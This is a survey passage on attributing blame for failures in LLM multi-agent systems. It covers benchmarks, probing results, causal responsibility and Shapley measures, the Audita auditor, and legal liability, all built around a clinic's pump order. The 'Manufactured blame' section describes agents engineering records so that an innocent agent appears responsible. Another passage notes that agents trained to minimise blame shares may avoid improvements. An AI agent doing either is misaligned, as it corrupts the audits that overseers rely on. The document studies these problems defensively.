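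### Results in 2026

The methods below did not receive the correct answer to the task. On Who&When, they also lacked the agents' full inputs.

| Benchmark | Method | Model | Agent accuracy | Step accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, 126 shorter runs | Liao and colleagues | GPT-4o | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Who&When, 126 shorter runs | Guo and colleagues | Jev | 66.7% | 54.0% |
| Who&When, 58 longer runs | Liao and colleagues | GPT-4o | 74.1% | 32.8% |
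| Who&When, 58 longer runs | Guo and colleagues | Jev | 58.6% | 31.0% |
| Who&When, all 184 runs | Deng and colleagues | GLM-5.2 | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Who&When Pro, 300 text runs | Deng and colleagues | GLM-5.2 | 85.4% (89 runs) | 80.3% |
| Who&When Pro, 811 Magentic-One runs | Guo and colleagues | Jev | 84.0% | 80.9% |

Because the models and test sets differ, the table cannot show which method is best. Comparisons within a study are more useful. With GLM-5.2 on Who&When, DeFA had a step accuracy of 52.7%, compared with 43.5% for the next best method. With Jev, a model that gives probabilities for a fixed list of answers, BLADE beat reading the whole transcript at once by 2.2 to 11.1 points, depending on the test set.

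TraceElephant provides full traces. The best method there, which used replay, correctly identified the agent in 66.7% of cases and the step in 33.3% when it had the task's correct answer, and in 60.6% and 27.6% without it. Among the models Chen and colleagues compared, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o did relatively well. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) later used the same failures but made the task harder by discarding the agents' inputs, so its scores are not comparable with these.

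Errors are hardest to find in long transcripts, where investigators most need help. DeFA found the exact step that caused the failure in only 17.2% of Who&When runs with 33 to 130 steps. In TraceElephant's Magentic-One runs, accuracy was 8% when the decisive error came in the first third of the run and 52% when it came in the last third. An early planning mistake may cause no visible trouble until much later.

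Newer models can do fairly well with a simple prompt. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Terra found the right step in 52.4% of the shorter Who&When transcripts tested, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 39.3% of the longer ones. The second figure is uncertain because the percentages imply only 28 longer transcripts. Opus 4.8 got one more right than either GPT-5.6 Terra or Claude Opus 5.

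### What the models detect

A model that names the wrong step may have missed the error, or detected it and still given the wrong answer. Zheng and colleagues investigated this with seven small open models. A model internally represents the transcript it processes as lists of numbers. The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of these numbers, to distinguish decisive steps from others. Given a new transcript, the probe scored every step and selected the one with the highest score.

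The probes did much better than the models' own answers. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the probe found the right step in 47.6% of the shorter transcripts, compared with 14.3% for the best of three prompting methods. Zheng and colleagues call this the "knows-but-won't-say" gap.

A technique called grafting is meant to make the models use this information. Some attention heads, the parts of a model that select which earlier text to draw on, focused on the decisive step more often than other heads did. Grafting takes a vote among these heads and pushes the model's answer towards the winning step. It raised Qwen 2.5 7B's step accuracy to 30.2% on the shorter transcripts.

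These results do not establish that the models understood the errors, because the probes may have picked up patterns in the benchmark. The probes learned from labelled transcripts, while the prompted models did not. Chen and colleagues found, for example, that decisive errors in Magentic-One tend to come early. Zheng and colleagues compared their probes only with prompting and grafting. Adding a classifier given only each step's position and the agent's name would show how much such patterns help. A method relying on them could score well on Who&When and still fail on the clinic's agents.

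### From finding an error to assigning blame

An engineer wants to know which change would prevent the failure from recurring, while someone deciding who should pay for the pumps needs to know whether an agent, or the company behind it, did something it should not have done. The formulas used by Zhang and colleagues and by Liao and colleagues depend only on whether correcting a step would have saved the task. The clinic would have avoided the loss if the planning agent had told the buying agent to demand a data sheet, so a literal reading of the formulas could identify step 1 as the cause, even though the planning agent gave the right voltage and no rule required it to say more.

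BLADE comes closer to judging fault because it checks whether agents used information properly. But the misuse it flags is often not what caused the failure. On Who&When, 11.9% of the decisions BLADE flagged as misuse were the decisive step, compared with 5.2% of the decisions it did not flag.

All these methods can only identify agents in the transcript, so they miss the employee who entered the wrong voltage in the supplier's catalogue and the manager who decided that an $8,000 order needed no signature. Naming a single agent is also a poor way to describe a failure that required several errors, such as a false answer followed by a missed check.

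The benchmarks also differ from most disputes. Their failures are mostly wrong answers or broken code rather than harm to other people, and the agents in each run all serve the same user. Who&When and TraceElephant do not test whether a method still works when one side has altered or trimmed the transcript to protect its own agent.

A wrong answer also does more harm in a dispute than in debugging. DeFA's step accuracy was 52.7%, so it chose the wrong step in 87 of 184 cases. An engineer can tolerate this because they can try a suggested repair and discard it if it doesn't work. Deng and colleagues used DeFA's diagnoses to revise the instructions of agents that edit spreadsheets. The agents were 6 to 15 percentage points more accurate on new tasks than with instructions revised by an existing method. But an arbitrator who relied on the same diagnoses could order a supplier to refund $8,000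 for another company's mistake.

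## Measuring shared responsibility among agents

When it takes several errors to cause a failure, as it did with the pump order, investigators still have to determine how much each agent contributed. Philosophers and computer scientists have developed several ways to measure this. Most measure causal responsibility, the degree to which an agent's act or omission brought about the outcome, whether or not the agent was at fault. Fault also depends on what the agent was supposed to do.

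### Where the but-for test fails

Lawyers often start with the but-for test, under which an event caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. The test works when both errors in the pump order were needed for the loss to happen. Suppose the checking agent could have looked up the model number and found that the pump needs 230 volts. Either a true answer from the sales agent or a proper check would then have prevented the loss, so both errors pass the test.

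Now suppose the clinic has no checking agent, and its planning agent sends the buying agent a list of suitable pumps. The list wrongly gives this model's voltage as 120, a figure the planning agent took from an outdated web page. The sales agent independently gives the same wrong voltage, and the buying agent orders a pump if either source gives 120 volts. Correcting only one of these errors would not have stopped the order, so neither passes the but-for test, although the clinic would have lost nothing if both agents had been right. Philosophers call such an outcome overdetermined.

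The test also fails under preemption, when one cause takes effect before another can. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) uses a well-known example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first. The bottle would have broken without her throw, because Billy's rock would have hit it. Yet most people would say that Suzy broke it and Billy didn't.

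### Actual causes

Halpern's paper revises a definition of "actual cause" that he developed with the computer scientist Judea Pearl. An investigator lists the relevant facts as variables and writes equations for how they depend on one another. For the pump order, let L be the loss, S the sales agent's false answer, C the missed check and P the planning agent's wrong entry. The two cases are:

- both errors needed: L = S and C
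- either error enough: L = S or P

A set of facts X is an actual cause of the loss if it meets three conditions:

1. The facts in X and the loss all occurred.
2. Changing the facts in X would have prevented the loss, possibly while holding some other facts, W, fixed as they really were.
3. X contains nothing unnecessary, so no smaller part of it would have been enough.

When both errors were needed, S and C are each a cause on their own. When either was enough, the cause is S and P together, and each is part of it. In the bottle example, the investigator holds fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit. The bottle then survives if Suzy doesn't throw, so her throw is a cause. There is no fact the investigator could hold fixed that would make Billy's throw a cause. By the same reasoning, a reseller would not be a cause if it sent the clinic the same false voltage but the buying agent never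 opened the message because the supplier had already answered.

Which agent counts as a cause depends on which variables the investigator includes in the model. If Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, a model that omits whose rock hit it does not show which of them broke it. Researchers also disagree about how to define actual causation. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) compares twelve formal definitions, and Halpern writes that he knows of no convincing way to prove one right.

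One of Halpern's examples shows where the definition may differ from the law. Company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. If killing the fish takes 120 kilograms, each company is a cause. If it takes 50, the two together are a cause. If it takes 80, only A is a cause, because B's pollution made no difference. Halpern notes that the law would typically still want to count B as a contributor.

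Legal scholars have their own fix for the but-for test, called NESS, which *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) compares with the structural approach. An event is a NESS cause if it is a necessary element of some set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. The planning agent's wrong entry is a NESS cause because it was enough to trigger the order without the sales agent's answer.

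### Degrees of responsibility

An act either is or isn't an actual cause of an outcome, but *Responsibility and Blame*, by Chockler and Halpern, defines a degree of responsibility. The degree is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the act decisive. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each supporter's vote is already decisive, so each supporter's degree is 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other people would have to change their votes before any one vote became decisive, so each supporter's degree is 1/6.

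Alechina, Halpern and Logan (2017), in *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans*, use a version that fits Halpern's revised definition:

degree = 1 / (|X| + |W|)

Here |X| is the number of facts in the cause and |W| is the number of facts held fixed. If several choices of X and W work, the degree uses the smallest total, |X| + |W|. When both pump errors were needed, X contains one error and W is empty, so each error has degree 1. When either error alone was enough, X contains both errors, so each has degree 1/2.

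A degree of 1 means only that changing that one fact would have been enough to prevent the outcome. Degrees are therefore not shares and need not add up to one. When both errors were needed, each has a degree of 1 and the total is 2, but the companies do not owe $16,000 for an $8,000 loss.

The same formula applies to omissions. Alechina and colleagues treat a task that nobody performed as a possible cause of a failed plan. If a road project requires one team to lay cables and another to surface the road, and neither does, each omission has degree 1/2. But an investigator has to decide which omissions to include. For example, a nurse who walked past the clinic's computer also failed to object to the pump order, but nobody would list that as a cause unless checking orders was part of the nurse's job.

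Degrees of responsibility seem to match ordinary judgement fairly well. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes an experiment in which Gerstenberg and Lagnado asked people to judge the members of a group that had played a triangle-counting game. A modified version of Chockler and Halpern's model predicted the participants' judgements better than either a simple counterfactual model or one based on how far off each player's count was.

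Chockler and Halpern account for what an agent knew with a separate measure, the degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility that the agent should have expected before it acted. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one has live bullets, and nobody knows which. That marksman has responsibility 1 and the others 0, but all ten have blame 1/10. If the buying agent had good reason to think that 2% of suppliers' unsupported answers were wrong, its degree of blame for placing the order would be about 0.02. If public complaints showed that this supplier was wrong 30% of the time, the clinic could argue for 0.3, because the agent should have checked for complaints.

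### Dividing the total with Shapley values

An arbitrator who wants to split $8,000 needs numbers that add up. The Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the gains of cooperation, provides them. For a failure, let v(S) be the loss that the agents in a group S would have prevented by acting correctly while everyone else acted as they did. The share of agent i among n agents is

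φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum covers every group S that leaves out agent i. In other words, the investigator corrects the agents one at a time, notes how much of the loss each correction prevents, and averages the results over every possible order.

An investigator can correct two agents in only two orders. If the loss required both errors, the first correction prevents all of it and the second adds nothing. If either error alone was enough to cause the loss, the first correction prevents none of it and the second prevents all of it. In both cases, correcting a given agent prevents the whole loss in one order and none of it in the other, so each agent's average share is 1/2.

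| Measure | Both errors needed | Either error enough |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the but-for test | Both errors | Neither error |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 and 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Shapley share | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Shapley share of the loss | $4,000 each | $4,000 each |

Shapley shares are therefore the same whether the loss required both errors or either one was enough. The difference matters to an engineer because fixing either agent would have prevented the loss in the first case, but the second would have required fixing both.

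Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, argue for dividing a group's blame by Shapley value because it is the only method that meets three conditions: the shares add up to the group's total, renaming the agents changes nothing, and an agent that contributes at least as much as another to every possible group gets at least as large a share. The group's total blame depends on what it could have achieved by coordinating and how difficult that would have been. In one of their examples, 100 fishermen live by a lake whose fish will die out if ten or more overfish. Each expects the others to overfish, so none thinks his own choice matters, and a measure based on individual choices gives each almost no blame. If the fishermen could easily have agreed on a limit, the group deserves a lot of blame, and the Shapley value divides it among them.

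Some philosophers reject the requirement that the shares add up. Friedenberg and Halpern cite David Cooper, who compared collective responsibility to the flavour of a stew, which comes from how the ingredients combine, so that no ingredient accounts for a fixed part of it. If the sales agent had written "standard voltage" and each side had reasonably understood it differently, a formula would still divide the $8,000, and the precise shares would hide that no agent had done anything clearly wrong.

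Shapley values can also reward the wrong behaviour. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) shows that an agent's share of the blame can rise when its performance improves. If the sales agent's answer is taken as given, and either a request for a data sheet or a proper check would have prevented the loss, the buying and checking agents each get $4,000 of the blame. If the buying agent then starts skipping the check to get a 5% discount for ordering immediately, the loss falls from $8,000 to $7,600. But the checking agent can no longer prevent the loss, so the buying agent gets all the blame. A company that trained agents to minimise their Shapley shares could therefore teach them to avoid changes that reduce losses, although many people would accept the result in this example because skipping a check is worse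 conduct.

The alternatives have their own faults. The Banzhaf index gives every group of other agents equal weight, and the blame it assigns can add up to more than the loss. Suppose three agents vote on each order, two objections stop it, and all three agents miss an error that causes an $8,000 loss. One agent's objection would be decisive in two of the four possible combinations of the others' votes, so each agent is blamed for half the loss, or $4,000, which makes $12,000 in total. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a method that never increases an agent's blame when it performs better, but the method leaves some of the total blame unassigned.

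They also argue that missing information should never increase an agent's blame. They call this condition Blackstone consistency, after the jurist who thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. Under this condition, the sales agent would not receive a larger share of the blame merely because nobody can tell how it usually behaves. In their simulations, methods that assigned more blame in total were typically less reliable when information was missing.

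*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how to calculate Shapley values for LLM agents by replay, but this takes many runs. An exact calculation covers 16 combinations of agents for a system of four, but more than a million for a system of 20. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a continuous version of the Shapley value to handle about 1,670 times as many agents as earlier work.

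### How Audita reaches a verdict

*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) combines degrees of responsibility with signed records and explicit duties. Audita is a program for auditing harmful events, intended mainly for robots in factories and warehouses. Every message between agents carries its author's signature, the effect the author intends and citations of the earlier messages the author is acting on. In the pump order, the buying agent's purchase message would cite the planning agent's request, the sales agent's answer and the checking agent's pass. Audita stores the messages in a tamper-evident record and classifies them as certified, suspect or missing.

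The operator defines the harm as a condition that software can test, such as "the delivered pumps do not run on 120 volts". Audita then works in four steps:

1. It traces the citations back from the harm and discards any message whose intended effect never reached the outcome. This removes preempted messages, such as the reseller's unopened one.
2. It finds the smallest sets of messages and omissions whose change would have prevented the harm, and grades each with 1/(|X| + |W|). An agent gets the highest grade of any of its messages or omissions.
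3. It reruns the events with each supposed cause changed, and reports the cause only if the risk of harm falls by a set amount.
4. It reports separately on duty (what each agent had to do), breach (whether the agent failed to do it), causation (its degree of responsibility) and harm (how serious the outcome was).

Du and Chen take these four headings from the law of negligence. For the pump order, suppose the two companies had registered the duties below and the supplier's catalogue correctly gave 230 volts. The harm is $8,000, and the other findings might be:

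| Agent | Duty | Breach | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Pass on the manager's requirements accurately | No | 1 |
| Sales | Give the voltage in the catalogue | Yes | 1 |
| Buying | Get a data sheet before ordering | Yes | 1 |
| Checking | Look up the voltage of every model | Yes | 1 |

Even the planning agent has degree 1, because the clinic would not have ordered the pumps without its request. The degrees don't distinguish these agents, so the verdict depends on their duties. Audita classifies an agent as culpable only if it breached a duty and contributed to the harm. It also uses the label "conduit" for agents that passed on someone else's error unchanged.

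Because Audita reports breach and causation separately, it can identify a breach that made no difference. Suppose the checking agent skipped its check, but the only database it could have used also gave 120 volts, so a proper check would have passed the order too. Audita would report the breach and find that the agent did not cause the loss. A method that only names a single culprit cannot report both findings.

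### Test results

Du and Chen first tested Audita on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Six agents worked on each problem: a planner, three solvers, an aggregator that combined the solvers' answers, and a verifier. The researchers inserted faults and measured responsibility error by adding up the differences between each agent's reported and true responsibility. A method that assigned 0 to two agents that were each 1/2 responsible would have an error of 1.

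| Method | Responsibility error |
|---|---|
| Language model acting as judge | 0.589 |
| Changing one step at a time | 0.408 |
| Audita without duties | 0.408 |
| Shapley values | 0.223 |
| Audita with the answer key | 0.170 |
| Audita without the answer key | 0.159 |

Audita's lead depends on its own duty findings, and without them it did worse than Shapley values. The "true" responsibilities in this test count only agents that breached a duty, but Shapley values are calculated without regard to duties, so a fairer comparison would have applied the same duties to the Shapley shares. The gap between Audita's last two scores is smaller than the variation between test sets, so hiding the answer key probably made little difference.

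Nearly all the failures had joint causes, meaning that a solver made an error and the aggregator failed to correct it. Du and Chen report the share as 95–98%, but their counts for the three test sets (56 of 57, 43 of 47 and 39 of 41) give 91–98%. The share is high partly by design, because the aggregator had a duty that, if met, would have prevented most of these failures. Joint causes may be less common in other systems.

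The second test used CulpaBench, a benchmark of more than 1,000 simulated accidents in a facility shared by robots and people. Audita had an error of 0 on the main accident types. The average error was 0.30 to 0.34 for language-model judges, depending on how they read the record, and 0.45 for Shapley values. The answer key was calculated from Audita's own definitions by separate code, so the perfect score shows that the software applies those definitions correctly, but not that they are the right ones.

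In 300 accidents that no agent had caused, the judges named a culprit every time, although their instructions allowed them to answer "NONE"; Audita named nobody. In another 74 accidents, a robot struck a maintenance worker because an agent had failed to order a halt. The judges blamed an innocent agent in 67% to 100% of runs unless the researchers listed the agent at fault as a candidate. An arbitrator who asks a model "which agent did this?" may therefore get the name of an innocent agent when no agent is to blame or when the agent at fault failed to act. The main judge was Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from 2024, so newer models may do better.

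Du and Chen based CulpaBench on 42 public records of robot accidents, but none of these accidents was overdetermined. They took the overdetermined type from legal and philosophical writing. In every accident type they tested, W could be left empty, which reduces the formula to 1/|X|. The tests therefore provide little evidence of how well Audita handles cases where an investigator has to hold other facts fixed.

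On the arithmetic problems, Shapley values had a lower error than Audita (0.041 against 0.111) when the agents ran on Qwen2.5-7B, the weakest of the three models tested, but Audita did better with the other two. On the Who&When transcripts, which nobody can rerun, a reduced version of Audita was no better than the judges at identifying the responsible agent. Neither test involved physical robots or a commercial system.

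### What Audita assumes

Audita's strongest guarantees require investigators to rerun the system exactly, with the same model, software and random settings. They must also run one replay at a time, because running several at once can change the results slightly. Companies that rent a model over the internet usually cannot meet these conditions. In that case, Audita can estimate how much the risk changes by repeating the run many times, but the result is not exact.

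The guarantees also assume that agents influence one another only through recorded messages. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination outside the record, Audita missed an average of 0.157 of the responsibility but did not assign it to other agents.

Finally, Audita assumes that nobody has stolen a signing key, so it could not settle a claim by the supplier that an intruder had used its key.

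Missing records do less damage. If someone deleted the planning agent's wrong entry from the case where either error alone was enough, Audita would report the sales agent's degree of responsibility as between 1/2 and 1. It would also flag the gap and identify the author of the missing message. In 450 tests with deleted records, the true degree always fell within the reported range.

Computing time limits the size of the incidents Audita can handle. Each additional possible cause roughly doubled the search time, from about a second with eight causes to about a minute with 14.

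### Manufactured blame

An agent can make an innocent agent look responsible without forging anything. Suppose the supplier's sales agent gives a false voltage only when the clinic's buying agent asks, and cites that question in its answer. Without the question, the false answer and the loss would not have happened, so the question has a degree of responsibility of 1. The records are genuine, and a replay would confirm the result.

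Du and Chen describe a subtler method, in which the attacker removes a backup cause of the harm. While that cause is present, the harm would happen whatever an innocent agent did. Once the attacker removes it, the harm depends on the innocent agent's action.

They tried both methods in 600 simulated incidents. The innocent agent's degree of responsibility rose to 1 every time, but Audita never found that agent culpable, because the agent had breached no duty. Audita also compared the attacker's behaviour with a standard declared for it, and identified the departures that had made the innocent agent decisive. These attacks came from the same theory as the defence, so other kinds of attack might succeed.

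This is a good reason not to base payments on degrees of responsibility alone, since a dishonest supplier could otherwise program its agents to draw customers' agents into every failure.

### Who sets the duties

Separating breach from causation protects an agent that follows the rules, but it also leaves some harmful mistakes unpunished. Suppose the supplier's catalogue wrongly lists 120 volts, and the sales agent's only duty is to repeat the catalogue accurately. Clearing the sales agent would overlook a harmful error, but holding it responsible would mean punishing it for doing as it was told.

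Du and Chen prove that no standard that relies only on the record can avoid this problem if agents that follow the rules can make honest mistakes. Such a standard cannot both clear all compliant conduct and catch every wrong answer that causes harm, because an honest but harmful mistake would have to pass and fail the same test. They also show that, where a compliant agent could produce a plausible record for any answer, a standard that avoided the problem would have to tell right answers from wrong ones. For the pump order, it would have to work out the pump's true voltage.

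An arbitrator could read the true voltage on the pump's label, but this would not show that the sales agent had broken a rule. Audita could assess the employee who wrote the catalogue entry only if that person's actions and duties were also recorded.

Whether an agent is found culpable often depends on which duties it is assigned. When Du and Chen changed only the duties and kept the causal facts the same, the finding of culpability reversed in 69.8% of cases. For example, if the sales agent also had to confirm voltages with the manufacturer, it would be culpable for repeating the wrong catalogue entry. The duties also determine which omissions Audita can consider, because it records an omission only when a duty required the missing action.

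Audita takes its duties from a registry and does not decide who should write them. Du and Chen intend its verdicts as evidence for insurers, regulators and courts, not as a division of legal liability. If the supplier wrote the duties for its own agent, it could require only that the agent repeat the catalogue, while the clinic would probably want a signed data sheet for every model. The companies could agree on duties before they trade, but a small clinic may have little power to change a large supplier's terms. An online marketplace could set one standard for all its members, but it would have a reason to keep the sellers' duties light if it earns a fee on each sale.

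## Legal liability of developers, deployers and users

Knowing which agents caused a loss does not settle who has to pay for it. An agent can't be made to pay, because it is not a legal person, meaning a human or an organisation that can own property, make contracts and answer a lawsuit. For the clinic to get its $8,000 back, a court has to order some person or company to pay, and its reasons may have little to do with how much each agent contributed to the loss. For example, a seller that promises a 120-volt pump owes the buyer one, however careful the seller was.

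The clinic could base a claim on contract, agency, negligence or product liability. Each requires proof of different facts, so a record that is enough to win on one basis may be useless on another.

### Contract

The clinic's best claim is that the supplier broke a contract. The clinic first has to show that a contract existed, even though nobody at either company read the agents' messages. Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law, covers this situation. As enacted in Minnesota Statutes' *Automated Transactions*, it lets two parties' electronic agents form a contract even if no person knew what the agents were doing or reviewed the terms. Every state except New York has adopted UETA, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. New York has its own statute. The federal E-SIGN Act also prevents courts from rejecting a contract merely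 because electronic agents formed it, provided the agents' actions are legally attributable to the party it would bind.

UETA's drafters had simpler software in mind, and their official comment describes an electronic agent as a tool that works within preset programming and says that its user is responsible for the results. But they also expected that programs might one day act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and wrote that courts could interpret the definition of an electronic agent to include them. A supplier would therefore struggle to argue that its agent was too independent to make a contract.

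Section 14 leaves the terms of the contract to ordinary law. For goods sold in the US, this is Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code, under which a seller's factual statement about the goods is an express warranty if it forms part of the basis of the bargain. The clinic would need to prove five things:

| What the clinic must prove | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The supplier promised 120 volts | The signed reply, and the credential that links the sales agent to the supplier |
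| The promise was part of the bargain | The question about voltage, sent just before the order |
| The pumps need 230 volts | The label or an engineer's test |
| The clinic complained within a reasonable time | A dated notice to the supplier |
| The size of the loss | The invoice and the price of replacements |

The clinic does not have to show that anyone was careless or explain why the sales agent gave the wrong answer, so the supplier's deleted log matters little. If the clinic rejects the pumps and buys 120-volt replacements at $220 each, it can claim the $8,000 it paid plus the extra $800 the replacements cost.

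The supplier's best defence is probably its terms of sale, which might provide that the data sheet overrides anything the supplier's agents say, or limit the buyer's remedy. US courts often enforce such terms between businesses. Article 2 makes it hard to promise something and disclaim it in the same contract, but if the parties sign a final written agreement, the supplier may be able to keep the earlier promise out of evidence. The buying agent could accept these terms without anyone at the clinic reading them, and section 14 could still bind the clinic.

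A company may also want to get out of a contract that software made by mistake. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered cryptocurrency trades that programs had made at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine, which ran the exchange, had cancelled the trades, and the majority held that it had no right to. To decide whether B2C2 had knowingly taken advantage of a mistake, the judges examined what its programmer knew, and they concluded that it had not. Those programs always gave the same output for the same input, but someone who writes instructions for an LLM agent may have little idea what it will offer. A court would therefore learn less from examining what that person knew.

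### Authority and vicarious liability

Agency law determines when one person's acts bind another. A human sales clerk binds an employer by acting with actual authority, which the employer has given, or apparent authority, which customers reasonably infer from the employer's conduct. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, not as agents in this sense. The sales agent's promise would therefore count as the supplier's own, with much the same result as if a clerk had made it. To prove this, the clinic could use the agent's credential and any web page inviting customers to ask it questions.

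Authority matters more when an agent exceeds its mandate. Suppose the buying agent had ordered 400 pumps for $80,000. If the supplier had seen the grant with its $9,000 limit, it could not reasonably have believed that the clinic had authorised the order. If the clinic had given its agent a credential with no visible limit, the supplier would have a good argument for payment. A principal that hides its spending limit to keep a bargaining advantage therefore takes on some legal risk.

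Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for wrongs that an employee commits in the course of work, even if the employer was careful. The claimant must prove the wrong, the relationship and the link to the job. Gabison and Xian explain that courts look at the contract and at how much control the employer had. Hiring an independent contractor ordinarily does not create this liability. A supplier that writes its sales agent's instructions controls the agent closely, but a company that sends a task to a stranger's agent may have no more control than a client has over a contractor.

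The doctrine is awkward to apply to software, however. An agency relationship requires both sides to agree, and Gabison and Xian argue that current LLM agents cannot genuinely do so. An LLM agent also owes no legal duties, so a court could not simply find that it had committed a wrong. The court might have to ask whether a human who gave the same answer would have committed one.

A company can also be the legal agent of another company. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California held in 2024 that a software vendor could be the agent of employers that had delegated the screening of job applicants to it. In 2025 the court let older applicants pursue age discrimination claims together. The court's reasoning gives injured people a way to sue a vendor as well as its customers, though neither order decided whether the software had discriminated.

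In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the legal scholar Noam Kolt uses agency law to identify three familiar problems with AI agents: an agent may know things its principal does not, exercise discretion the principal did not intend, and fail to be loyal. Principals usually respond with incentives, monitoring and penalties. Kolt argues that these may work badly when an agent makes decisions people cannot interpret, and makes them at great speed and scale. He calls for technical and legal systems that make agents' activity visible and support liability, partly because an LLM agent, unlike a human clerk, is not deterred by the threat of a personal lawsuit.

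### Negligence

For a negligence claim, the clinic would have to prove that the supplier owed it a duty of care, acted less carefully than a reasonable company would and so caused a foreseeable loss. The clinic's own trace contains the false answer. But whether the supplier was careless depends on how it tested the sales agent, who maintained its catalogue and how it handled earlier complaints, and the supplier holds nearly all the evidence about these.

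Most US states also restrict negligence claims over purely financial losses. Under the economic loss rule, a buyer with disappointing goods usually has to rely on the contract unless the goods injured someone or damaged other property. Negligent misrepresentation is sometimes an exception, but the clinic would have to show that the supplier carelessly gave it false information and that the clinic reasonably relied on that information. The supplier would reply that a careful buyer asks for a data sheet before spending $8,000. If a court agreed, it might reduce the clinic's damages or reject the claim.

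*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), an early case about a single chatbot, involved a similar claim. The airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that passengers could apply for a bereavement discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but another page of the airline's website ruled out applications after travel. Air Canada denied liability for what the chatbot had said. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. It held the airline responsible for all the information on its website and awarded about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

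The tribunal handles small claims in British Columbia, and its decisions do not bind other courts. It saw no reason why a customer should check one part of a website against another. A court might expect more checking from a clinic that runs an agent for that purpose.

Principals can also be negligent in choosing or supervising an agent. Gabison and Xian suggest that a person who carelessly selects the first agent could be liable for negligent selection. If that agent then recruits others, a claim over those later choices is more likely to concern negligent supervision. If the clinic's agents had ordered the wrong pumps and a patient had been hurt, the patient's lawyer would ask why the clinic let agents buy medical equipment without human approval, and whether anyone had tested the checking agent. Meeting minutes and test reports could be more important evidence than the trace of the order.

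### Product liability

Product liability can make a manufacturer pay without proof that it was careless. In the US, claimants usually have to show a defect in the product's design, manufacture or warnings, and can sue any company in the supply chain. This is of little help to the clinic, because the pumps work perfectly at 230 volts and the economic loss rule would normally block a claim for their price.

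The clinic might instead argue that the sales agent was defective, but US courts have not settled when software counts as a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal court in Florida ruled in May 2025 that product liability claims could proceed against the maker of a companion chatbot, to the extent that they concerned the app's design and not the ideas it expressed. The parties later settled, so the court never decided whether the app was defective.

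The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) explicitly treats software as a product, and its recitals include software that runs in the cloud. Free open-source software developed outside a business is exempt. The directive covers products that companies first put on the market or into service from December 9, 2026. EU countries must apply it through their own laws.

In a reversed version of the pump order, a European clinic needs 230-volt pumps, but the sales agent sells it 120-volt ones, and one overheats and burns a patient. The patient can claim compensation for the burn under the directive, but the clinic cannot recover the price of the pumps, because only natural persons have a right to compensation. The directive also excludes damage to the defective product itself and to property used only for professional purposes.

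The patient normally has to prove the defect, the injury and the causal link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once the patient has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, such as the agents' logs. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. If technical complexity still makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both, as long as the patient shows that the presumed fact is likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

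These rules may not help when the evidence no longer exists. The duty to disclose covers evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so a supplier that deleted its log on schedule long before the lawsuit might argue it had nothing to disclose. The patient would then have to rely on the presumption for technically difficult cases.

Several of the directive's provisions suit agents that work with other agents. A court judging whether a product is defective considers the product's ability to learn after sale and the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it. The court also considers whether a product meant to prevent damage failed to do so, which could apply to a checking agent that approves the wrong voltage. The sales agent is a harder case because the directive's recitals exclude information from the definition of a product. A court would have to decide whether "230 volts" was a software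 malfunction or false information.

Under the directive, a deployer counts as a manufacturer if it develops a product for its own use, or if it substantially modifies someone else's product and puts it into service. A clinic that built its own buying agent, or altered a vendor's agent enough to create a new hazard, could therefore face the patient's claim itself. Manufacturers can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence may appeal to companies whose models behave in ways that researchers cannot yet explain.

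### Laws and guidance written for AI

In California, a company cannot defend itself by arguing that its agent acted on its own. *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since January 1, 2026, added *Civil Code section 1714.46*, under which a defendant that developed, modified or used AI may not assert that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

The section does not make anyone automatically liable. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and can argue that another "person or entity" shares the fault. An agent is probably neither a person nor an entity, so a supplier that wanted to blame the buying agent would have to blame the clinic it buys for.

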